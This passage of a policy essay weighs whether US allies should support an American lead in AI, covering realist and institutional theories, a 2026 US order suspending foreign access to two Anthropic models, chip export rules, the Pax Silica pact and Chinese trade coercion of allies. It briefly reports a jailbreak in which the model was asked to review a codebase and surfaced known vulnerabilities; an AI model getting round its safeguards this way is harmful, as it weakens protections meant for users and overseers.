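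These are serious reasons to fear a permanent dictatorship, but they mostly concern how a government treats the people it rules. Citizens of allied countries cannot vote in American elections, so American institutions protect them indirectly. Congress can obstruct a president who bullies an ally, a free press exposes what he is doing, companies object to losing customers, and the next election may replace him. Research has also found that established democracies almost never go to war with each other.

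Democracies do sometimes coerce each other by means short of war. In 1956 the Eisenhower administration withheld financial support for the pound until Britain agreed to leave the Suez Canal. Many people think Eisenhower was right, but the United States, Britain's closest ally, had still used a fellow democracy's financial dependence to put pressure on it.

**So allies should help.** This doesn't quite follow even if all four premises hold, because an American lead can be better for an ally than a Chinese one but worse than no large lead. The case for helping also depends on how much an ally's help would add to the lead and what the ally would lose by giving it. Unlike the Netherlands, New Zealand could add almost nothing, and it might lose trade with China by helping. Supporters can fairly answer that there would be no coalition if every small ally reasoned this way. But that is an argument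 for a coalition whose members share the burdens and the benefits, and the American documents of 2025 contain no promise of one.

### What realist theory predicts

Realism in international relations holds that states must look after themselves because there is no government above them. The bleakest well-known version is John Mearsheimer's, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that great powers can hurt each other and can never be certain of each other's intentions, so each tries to gain as much power as it can. Whether they are democracies makes little difference, since a democracy faces the same uncertainty as a dictatorship.

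Someone who consistently applied Mearsheimer's theory could not accept the fourth premise as it stands. According to the theory, the United States has protected Japan and Germany to keep a rival from dominating Asia or Europe, and it can be expected to continue while that danger lasts. But if American AI became so strong that China could no longer threaten anyone, the United States would have less reason to protect allies such as Japan, which would at the same time lose their ability to object.

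The White House seems aware of the awkwardness. Its strategy describes Trump's foreign policy as realistic "without being 'realist'". But it also says that every nation should put its own interests first and that the outsized influence of stronger nations is a "timeless truth", and both claims are consistent with Mearsheimer's realism.

Stephen Walt offers allies a better realist argument for siding with Washington. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argues that states balance against threats more than against power. How threatening a state looks depends on its total strength, its distance, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. This helps explain why so many rich countries joined the United States in the Cold War even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. America was far from most of them and did not seem to want their territory.

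On Walt's account, Japan will side with the United States if it finds China more threatening, even if it doesn't think American intentions are kind. It has good reason to find China more threatening, since China is close by and claims islands that Japan governs. Canada's position is different because the United States is the only great power near it. If Canadians conclude from American conduct in 2025 and 2026 that American intentions have changed, Walt's theory predicts that they will try to reduce their dependence on the United States, even if they like China no better than before.

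AI also reduces the protection that distance gives a country. The United States can switch off a model in Seoul as quickly as one in Toronto, and a cyberattack from China can reach Lisbon as easily as Taipei.

### A leader that ties its own hands

The argument for backing Washington lacks a reason why weaker allies should accept American leadership, and G. John Ikenberry offers one in *After Victory* (2001). He asks why weaker states would accept an order led by a country that has just won a major war, when they fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. The winner can ease both fears by joining institutions with rules and procedures, giving the others a voice in decisions, and accepting some limits on what it may do. In return it gets cooperation that it would otherwise have to compel, and an order that may outlast its period of greatest strength. Ikenberry thinks democracies can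 bind themselves more credibly than other states, because outsiders can watch them make decisions and lobby the people who make them.

His main examples are NATO and the economic institutions created after 1945. This addition makes the fourth premise much more plausible. The premise would then be that a democratic leader will use its power well towards allies because it has ensured that misusing that power would harm its own interests.

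The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. In 1990 Mearsheimer expected that the United States would probably leave Europe once the Soviet threat had gone, and that NATO might then fall apart. NATO instead took in new members. But in 1971, when the United States could no longer afford to keep the dollar tied to gold, President Nixon ended the link without consulting the allies whose currencies depended on it.

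The closest precedent for AI is the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner opens his final chapter with James Chadwick, the British physicist whose 1941 report helped persuade Washington to build the bomb. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work and not to use the weapon against anyone else without each other's consent. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

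Here a democratic check worked against the ally, because Congress overrode a promise that the president had made in secret. Britain eventually regained access because it had acquired a capability that Washington could no longer withhold. Supporters of an American lead might reply that the United States never used its nuclear monopoly to coerce Britain, and that it helped found NATO while Britain was still shut out of its nuclear secrets. Both points are true, and they suggest that an ally can be safe under an American lead without being an equal partner in it.

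For AI, Ikenberry's premise needs evidence that an adviser could check. The adviser could look at whether Washington has promised access to its models, with consequences for itself if it broke the promise, and whether it has kept such a promise when breaking it would have been useful. Other evidence would be whether allies have votes on the rules or physical control of something, such as a copy of a model's weights on their own soil, and whether the arrangement would survive a president who disliked it. Speeches about shared values are not evidence on any of these points. An organisation modelled on Intelsat, with voting shares fixed by treaty, would provide much of the evidence needed.

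The White House strategy criticises earlier leaders for having "lashed American policy to a network of international institutions", and calls for reforming such bodies to serve American interests. It also proposes a network, convened by Washington, in which allies share the burden of defence. This would bind the allies to do more, but the proposal places no matching limit on the United States.

The coalition that Aschenbrenner expected hasn't formed either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checks his forecasts against events up to May 2026, finds that most of the technology and electricity forecasts it examines held up well, but most of the political ones did not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and Washington had loosened its chip controls and was making deals with countries individually. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later,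 so he may yet be right. So far, though, the developments he expected to make American AI powerful are further along than the coalition that would give allies a place in it.

Ikenberry's theory may also fit a modest lead better than a decisive one. A winner binds itself partly because it expects its advantage to fade and because forcing others to obey takes a lot of effort and resources. A government with superintelligence might expect its advantage to last and coercion to be easy. If so, Washington has most reason to accept limits before it has a commanding lead, while it still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips.

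### The critics, and what supporters reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, disputes the assumption, shared by all five steps, that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. In *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the race to build uncontrollable AI a "suicide race" because, unlike an arms race, it would have no winner, and it would make no difference to Japan whose laboratory finished first. He proposes that the United States and China, out of self-interest, each stop their own companies from building uncontrollable systems while continuing to develop AI as a tool for medicine, science and industry.

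Aschenbrenner accepts that the danger is real but draws the opposite conclusion. He says a two-month lead would leave America no time for caution, while a two-year lead would let it spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. Once victory was certain, he argues, America could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted limits on superintelligence. Anthropic also expects a close race to discourage caution.

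A weakness in the reply is that a lead gives the leader time, but the plan doesn't require it to use that time for safety. The rivalry that was the reason for getting ahead will also be a reason to extend the lead. Tegmark's alternative has a weakness too, since each government would need some way to know that the other was keeping to its own rules. The disagreement is over whether it is easier to trust a leader to slow down or two rivals to hold back.

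Other critics say that companies promoted the race because they profited from it, and Transformer has collected the evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

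Companies also cite the race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says America will win by keeping its chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When an American official asks an ally to help beat China, the ally still has to find out which policy the official means and who profits from it.

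A belief can be true even if the people promoting it profit from it. Transformer acknowledges that some of the promoters are sincere. It also discloses that its own main funder paid for research groups that shaped President Biden's chip controls, so the critics have connections too. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner says he gave up close to a million dollars in OpenAI shares because he would not sign away his right to criticise the company, which suggests that he doesn't just write whatever pays.

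The promoters' financial interests affect how much weight their forecasts deserve. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic forecasts, for example, depends on policies that would also hold back its Chinese competitors and help it sell abroad. An ally can check the present gap against sources with less at stake, such as Epoch AI's index, but it has no independent way to check the forecast.

Some people outside both countries raise a more basic challenge. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online post by a citizen of neither, objects that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Altman treat the superiority of American AGI as an axiom. It asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system.

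Most of the answers describe how the two governments treat their own people. Defenders of the United States cite its courts, elections and free press, and China's treatment of Uyghurs and Hong Kong. Others expect China to share the wealth from AI more equally, but one commenter replies that Xi dislikes welfare payments and prefers to spend on industry. A few answers concern foreigners. They argue that the world is more likely to hear about a dangerous accident in an American laboratory than in a Chinese one, though a sceptic responds that the top laboratories everywhere publish little. They also say that America had more people working on the safety of advanced AI, and that "America First" is at least controversial among American intellectuals, whereas one commenter who had discussed it with people in China said they were puzzled that a country might have any other policy.

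These advantages are real, though smaller than supporters usually claim, and the comment about attitudes in China is based on a handful of conversations. Another participant doubts that the choice ever arises as the post frames it, since hardly anyone gets to decide between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. A policy can instead change whether China reaches AGI six to 12 months after the United States or three to six. When the US government asks an ally to join a chip embargo or to buy only American models, the ally has to judge whether those extra months are worth what it would give up.

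## How Washington has treated allies with its lead

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two strongest models. The order made no exception for citizens of Japan, Britain or any other ally. Until then, people who argued about American restraint in AI had relied mostly on older cases such as Suez and the atomic bomb. Washington's record in AI itself now includes this order, two years of changing rules on chips, and a supply-chain pact called Pax Silica.

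### The shutdown of June 2026

The order was an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in Boston as an export to that person's home country, which is probably why the directive covered people living in the United States.

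The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The likely difficulty is that a developer knows a customer's account and payment card but rarely the customer's nationality, and one company account in Ohio may serve engineers from Canada, India and Germany.

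The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to identify their users. Allies have reason to watch for this, because in June the government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off American voters and businesses. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, the next directive could spare Americans, and a president would face much less backlash at home for issuing it.

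The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and officials may have known something they left out of the letter. But without published reasons, a customer in Lyon or Tokyo could not tell whether the danger was real or how long the interruption would last.

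Before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards, alongside the US government and several private organisations. British citizens later lost access along with everyone else, with no exemption for Britain's help.

The shutoff did limited harm because it was brief and Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch to an older one the same evening. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, Reiners (2026) describes the shutoff as a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had.

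Anthropic did not object to a government blocking a dangerous model, but it wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a process would not give allies a vote, but it would also help them, because their governments could read the statute and see in advance what might cause an interruption.

### The guarantee the European Union sought

Within days of the directive, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced American models. The scheme appealed to allies because it would have distinguished them from other foreign nationals. Reiners reports that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

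In late June the European Union's most senior digital policy official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration. His main request, according to Reiners, was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models. He left without even an informal guarantee.

Europe did get informal assurances that joining the pact would not oblige the EU to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines, which persuaded France to stop holding up EU membership. So Washington was willing to say that the pact would add no new duties for Europe, but it would not accept any duty of its own as a supplier. The concession was also fairly small, since American rules already cover some chipmaking machines built in Europe.

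There are innocent reasons to refuse a guarantee. If officials believe that a model can help someone break into a power grid, they want to be able to shut it down at once, and few presidents would promise a foreign government not to. But Washington could have made a promise that allowed for emergencies, for instance by guaranteeing European customers the same treatment as American ones. By Ikenberry's standard, June was a good time for a leader to bind itself, because Washington wanted the EU's signature and European governments had just seen why they might need protection. The EU signed anyway, 13 days after the shutdown, which suggests that it thought staying out would be worse.

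Washington's refusal to promise that it will let American suppliers sell AI chips to Europe looks odder given the trade agreement between the two sides. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips under that agreement.

### Who may buy chips

The June directive looks improvised, whereas the Biden administration tried to create a complete system with its January 2025 chip rule, known as the AI diffusion rule. Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks, describes the rule as a three-tier worldwide licensing framework for high-end chips and certain AI models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to places willing to accept safety and security conditions.

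The tiers divided America's allies. Washington put 18 partners in the first tier, including Japan, South Korea, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, and they faced few limits. It put Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states in the second, although all are NATO members. A second-tier country could import roughly 50,000 advanced processors through 2027, and more if it or its companies met extra conditions. China and Russia were in the third tier and could get almost nothing. A data-centre company in Berlin could have bought freely, while its competitor in Warsaw, inside the same single market, would have faced a national cap.

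Poles had good reason to resent this, but a Polish minister could work out from the rule where the country stood and what it would take to get more chips. The June directive gave no basis for working out either.

The second tier never came into force. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Kharon notes that Nvidia had publicly opposed the rule and that the administration's reasons matched the industry's complaints. But the announcement was only a press release, and the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months while officials declined to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury found that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release counted as a rule.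 In practice Poland was better off than under the caps, but its access depended on an announcement that officials could easily have withdrawn.

Washington was meanwhile loosening its restrictions on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the Commerce Department's policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers. According to Reiners, the reasoning was that these buyers would turn to Huawei if America restricted them too tightly. The H200 was not Nvidia's newest chip, whereas Fable 5 was a frontier model, so the two decisions are not exactly comparable. But the administration understood that customers look for another supplier when they cannot rely on the first one, and it acted on this with its main rival five months before it cut off its allies' citizens.

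In November 2026 the department changed direction again, with a rule on "remote access", which means renting computing power in someone else's data centre. Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but had not clearly stopped them from renting the same chips in, say, Malaysia. Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, other restricted countries or Macau. If a data centre starts serving such companies later, its owner needs the licence.

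The threshold is low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of computing power, and notes that the diffusion rule's licence exemption for small orders covered more than twice that amount. One Nvidia H100 processor counts as about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Noetra's planned cluster in Japan would be far larger.

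A Japanese company that rented 1,000 such processors in its Osaka data centre to a Chinese game developer would have to ask Washington for a licence, even though its staff are in Japan and no American takes part in the contract. If the company won't tell its chip supplier enough about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Japan may well agree that the Chinese military should not rent Japanese computers, but American law sets the limit and American officials decide the application.

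The second part of the rule requires a licence for certain advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose. The department considers these countries more likely than others to pass chips on to prohibited users. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore import chips without the licence that its Singaporean competitor needs. This exemption could be a sensible precaution, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage. The remote-access part does not exempt American operators, which suggests that the rule as a whole was not meant to help them.

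WilmerHale doubts whether the department had the legal power to do all this. The department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, but Congress has not passed the bill. The official announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the firm reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. An ally that wants to know what Washington will allow next year must follow these disputes as well as the published rules.

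The November rule also brought one clear improvement by formally rescinding the diffusion rule and its tiers, so Poland no longer ranks below Germany even on paper. Dechert adds that the old controls on model weights are gone too. An American company can now sell chips to most allies without a special licence, as long as not too much of the chips' computing power ends up serving China.

### Pax Silica

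The Trump administration's main offer to allies is Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a short, legally non-binding statement that they share an interest in reliable supply chains for AI and will work together to secure them.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, described its purpose more bluntly in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He said that America must win in innovation, market share and supply chains, and that winning market share means making American-led systems "the global default". He also warned that America's opponents were weaponising supply chains and that "dependency is being used as a leash", a complaint a European official could have made about Washington two weeks after the June shutdown.

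The founding partners of Pax Silica were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Australia, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*. The Netherlands and the EU were missing at first. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* described this as a further sign of the transatlantic rift over security and technology. The Dutch absence was also a serious gap in an alliance about chips, because the chip-equipment maker ASML is Dutch.

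European governments disagreed about joining Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining because they wanted the EU to deal with Washington as a bloc. France and several other governments asked who would govern the pact, how it related to the G7, and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on export controls and foreign investment. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France objected most strongly, presenting the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, which weakened the case for holding out. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June.

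Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the member states' ambassadors authorised the EU's signature of the declaration without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. The title overstates the matter, since the declaration is not legally binding. But governments often use political commitments because they avoid parliamentary scrutiny, and voters have little chance to object until officials have begun to act on them.

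At a summit in Washington that month, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Pax Silica has grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists complaints that the pact is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind.

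Canada is absent even though it was in the first tier of the Biden rule. The table compares how several countries have fared under the two administrations.

| Country | Tier in the chip rule of January 2025 | In Pax Silica by mid-2026 | Signed in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia | First | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Netherlands | First | Yes | No |
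| Canada | First | No | No |
| Poland | Second | Yes, through the EU | No |
| Israel, India | Second | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Second | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Second | Yes | Yes |

Japan and Britain have been near the top throughout. Canada fell from the first tier to outside the inner circle, while two Gulf monarchies moved into it from the second tier. Wealth, minerals, chip factories and relations with the president might explain the present order, but democracy and defence treaties do not. An ally planning ten years ahead should not assume its current position will outlast the administration that gave it.

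The last column refers to the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints with the State Department's announcement. In the declaration, the signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security and that it is essential to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure in the AI supply chain. The declaration also provides for working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including ones on innovation policy, adoption and supply-chain hubs.

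No EU member was among the ten signatories. Three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy. The final text makes a small concession on "superintelligence" in a footnote, which explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

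The complaint about definitions seems justified. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors, among other things, "undue economic leverage". A cautious official could apply that to a Dutch lens, a Korean memory chip or a German doctoral thesis. A vague definition does less harm in a declaration than in a law, but working groups will now start from this one. The text is milder on autonomy than its critics feared, because it calls for cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each country its own rules.

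Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*. If he was right, their objections were more about wording and pride than the pact's direction.

The declaration offers allies very little evidence of restraint. It recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but it doesn't oblige any signatory to keep supplying another, to give notice before it stops, or to explain why afterwards. Its language about coercion and disruption would cover what happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June if an unfriendly government had done it. Signing the declaration did not keep Singapore off the list of risky destinations in the new chip rule, which the Commerce Department issued the same day.

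### What allies get in return

The most valuable benefit to allies has been everyday access, which is easy to overlook. On nearly every day of 2025 and 2026, people in allied countries could use most of the world's best AI models on about the same terms as Americans. The June directive affected two models from one company. A country that had refused American AI for fear of a shutdown would have lost far more than anyone lost from the shutdown itself.

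American companies spend heavily abroad. Amazon announced in 2024 that it would invest 2.26 trillion yen in its Japanese cloud business by 2027. The investment gives Japan jobs, skills and domestic computing capacity, but Amazon is still subject to American law.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. Some of the security benefits reach people outside the programme. When an American company repairs an operating system, for example, the update also protects a hospital in Seoul that uses it. However, Anthropic chooses the participants, and they learn of the flaws first.

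Pax Silica addresses allies' reliance on China for refined minerals, a danger most of them could not handle alone. China is the dominant refiner for 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. A new refinery needs buyers who will stay with it when Chinese prices fall, and a group that includes Australian mines, Japanese materials firms and American chip designers is more likely to provide them than any one country. This benefit is still mostly a prospect, and the editorial doubts that the group can reduce its reliance on China soon.

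The pact has also left its members more freedom than "vassalage", the infoLibre article's term for the EU's position, suggests. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to the AI organisation that China founded in July.

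For a country close to China or Russia, the American defence guarantee may outweigh everything else here. It is a reason to stay allied, but it doesn't depend on an American lead in AI, because Washington gave it decades before the technology existed. A lead could strengthen the guarantee by making American forces better at protecting Japan or Estonia, or weaken it in the way Mearsheimer's theory predicts.

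### Collateral damage or leverage

One reading of this record is that allies suffer from decisions that have little to do with them. Officials in Washington worry about a jailbreak or a Chinese company renting chips and use the most readily available tool, and no one involved in the decision represents allies such as Canada. Reiners takes roughly this view of the June directive. He calls European fears of a "kill switch" overblown and argues that the White House has ways to coerce allies without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to shut off their services.

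The June case supports him, because the directive had three features that someone designing a tool of coercion would have avoided. It came with no demand. It treated the citizens of every country alike, so no government could have escaped it by changing a policy. It also hurt American customers as much as foreign ones.

In the second reading, access has become a bargaining chip. Some of the evidence comes from Reiners himself, who thinks Washington wants allies to be loyal to American technology "while reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient". American law permits this. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the 2018 export control statute authorises the president to regulate exports to support foreign policy and economic objectives as well as national security. The National Security Strategy's offer to share technology is also conditional. The refusal to give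 the EU a guarantee fits this reading well, because a supplier that guarantees access can no longer use it to bargain.

None of the cases here shows Washington withholding a model or a chip from an ally to win a concession. It has pressed allies over their technology laws and courts, but so far it has had other tools for doing so. The first reading therefore explains the shutdown better. The second more naturally explains the months that followed, when officials who had seen the alarm in Europe could have calmed it with a fairly modest promise and did not. Both could be true, since a government can discover leverage by accident and then choose to keep it.

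The two readings lead to different predictions. If allies are collateral damage, future cut-offs will follow security scares, affect friendly and unfriendly governments alike, and end when the scares do. American companies that lose sales will push for exemptions, and the administration will eventually grant them because it gives up little by doing so. If access is leverage, cut-offs and delays will fall more heavily on some allies than others and coincide with disputes over trade, defence spending or digital regulation. A trusted-partner scheme might appear in either case, but its entry conditions would help show which reading is right. Requirements to guard data centres and check customers would suggest a concern with security, while requirements to buy American or drop a tax would suggest that Washington is using access as leverage.

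The June directive showed that an American official can end an ally's access in one evening without giving notice or reasons. It was not a failure of restraint in the strict sense of overriding an ally's own decisions, because Washington wasn't trying to change what any ally did. But every ally now knows that its access can be cut off this way, and a future president would not have to threaten a shutdown openly for a finance minister in Ottawa or Seoul to consider the possibility.

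The Commerce Department will soon provide further evidence as it decides licence applications case by case. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain an American licence. Similar decisions for Japanese and American operators in similar circumstances would support the first reading, while decisions that depend on an operator's nationality or its government's recent behaviour would give allies reason to put more weight on the second.

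## What a Chinese lead would mean for allies

Beijing has often attached demands to its measures against American allies, whereas Washington attached none to its shutdown of June 2026. None of the known Chinese cases involves AI models, so the evidence about how China would treat allies if it led in AI comes from its trade in other things, such as wine, package tours, car chips and rare earths. How well that evidence applies depends partly on the kind of lead China wants.

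### What Beijing wants from AI

China's official plans focus more on using AI than on reaching AGI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more specific "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets no date for AGI but calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

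Spending is harder to interpret. China's government set up its third chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), nearly six times as much as the AI fund it started in January 2025. These figures fit either aim, because a country needs chips both to train a frontier model and to run modest ones in its factories.

Graylin describes the difference between the two powers using the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can work together to catch a stag or hunt hares alone. In his account, the United States is chasing the stag (superintelligence) by itself, while China collects hares (practical uses of AI in manufacturing, health care and education). His best evidence is that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing made Chinese companies ask permission to buy it. He cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold. A government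 that expected the first country with AGI to win everything would probably have bought the chips, unless it feared that Washington would later cut off the supply.

Anthropic thinks China's leaders are highly motivated to make their country the leading AI power, and that its military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with American forces and then surpass them. Anthropic also says China could make up for having slightly weaker AI by spreading it faster through its economy and security services.

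Chinese companies don't necessarily share the state's priorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that in September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far larger than is common today.

Beijing's priorities may also change with its position. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in Chinese policy since 2017. When the leadership feels technologically vulnerable, it uses technology to promote growth, and when it feels strong, it reasserts control. "Wide use first" could therefore be the policy of a country that is behind. Advisers assessing a Chinese lead need to consider a more confident government than the one that wrote the 2025 plan.

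### Six disputes with American allies

China has repeatedly restricted trade with American allies in the past decade. In five of the six cases below, an ally's decision set off the dispute. In the sixth, a dispute between China and the United States led to the rare-earth controls of April 2025, which also hurt allies.

| Target | Trigger | What China did | Cost | Did the target yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
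| South Korea, from 2016 | It agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system | Stopped group tours, restricted Korean entertainment, closed most of the Lotte group's supermarkets in China | Chinese visitors fell by almost half in 2017, and Lotte sold its Chinese supermarkets | Partly: it kept the system but said it was not considering more |
| Australia, from 2020 | It called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 | Put heavy tariffs on barley and wine, and informally blocked coal, lobster and other goods | Wine sales to China almost disappeared, while many other exporters found new buyers | No: China lifted most of the barriers in 2023 and 2024 |
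| Lithuania, from 2021 | It let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei" | Blocked Lithuanian goods at customs and pressed foreign companies to drop Lithuanian parts | Direct exports to China collapsed, though they had been only about 1 percent of the total | No, although its president called the name a mistake |
| Many countries, 2025 | The United States raised tariffs on China | Required licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Suzuki stopped making one of its cars for a time, and some European parts plants halted | Allies had nothing to concede; Washington cut tariffs and eased some export controls |
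| Netherlands, 2025 | It took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker | Blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant | Honda and other carmakers halted some production | Partly: the government gave up control, but a court kept the Chinese chief executive suspended |
| Japan, from 2025 | Its prime minister said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response | Discouraged tourism, blocked seafood, restricted minerals and other goods with military uses | Chinese visitors halved, and supplies of several minerals stopped | No, as of November 2026 |

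Japan is the most recent and best documented case. According to the timeline in Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made her remark about Taiwan on 7 November 2025. Six days later Beijing demanded that she retract it and warned that Japan would otherwise bear the consequences. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to Japan's military and for any purpose that would strengthen it. In February it extended the ban to 20 Japanese organisations, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Takaichi said in January that Japan would not automatically join a war, but she didn't withdraw the remark.

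Civilian industry has borne much of the harm. China sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium, metals used in the magnets of electric cars, in the first months of 2026, and exports of some forms of tungsten fell to zero in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Carmakers need tungsten for precision tools. Japan has limited the damage by recycling. Mitsubishi Materials now gets about 70 percent of its tungsten from scrap, partly because of lessons from 2010, when China cut off rare earths in an earlier dispute. But scrap cannot replace everything, and by October Tokyo feared running out of yttrium within months, according to a Financial Times report cited in Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions*.

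According to the same article, Beijing says the controls are lawful and aim to stop Japan from rearming and acquiring nuclear weapons. This isn't absurd, since every major power restricts exports of military goods to countries it distrusts. But it doesn't explain the seafood ban or the advice to tourists. Jiji Press' *Japan Biz Community Working to Ease Tokyo-Beijing Tensions* reports that the number of Chinese visitors halved in the first nine months of 2026. Together with the demand for a retraction, the ban and the travel advice show Beijing using trade to try to change what an elected leader says about her own country's defence. Unlike the June directive, that is a failure of restraint in the strict sense.

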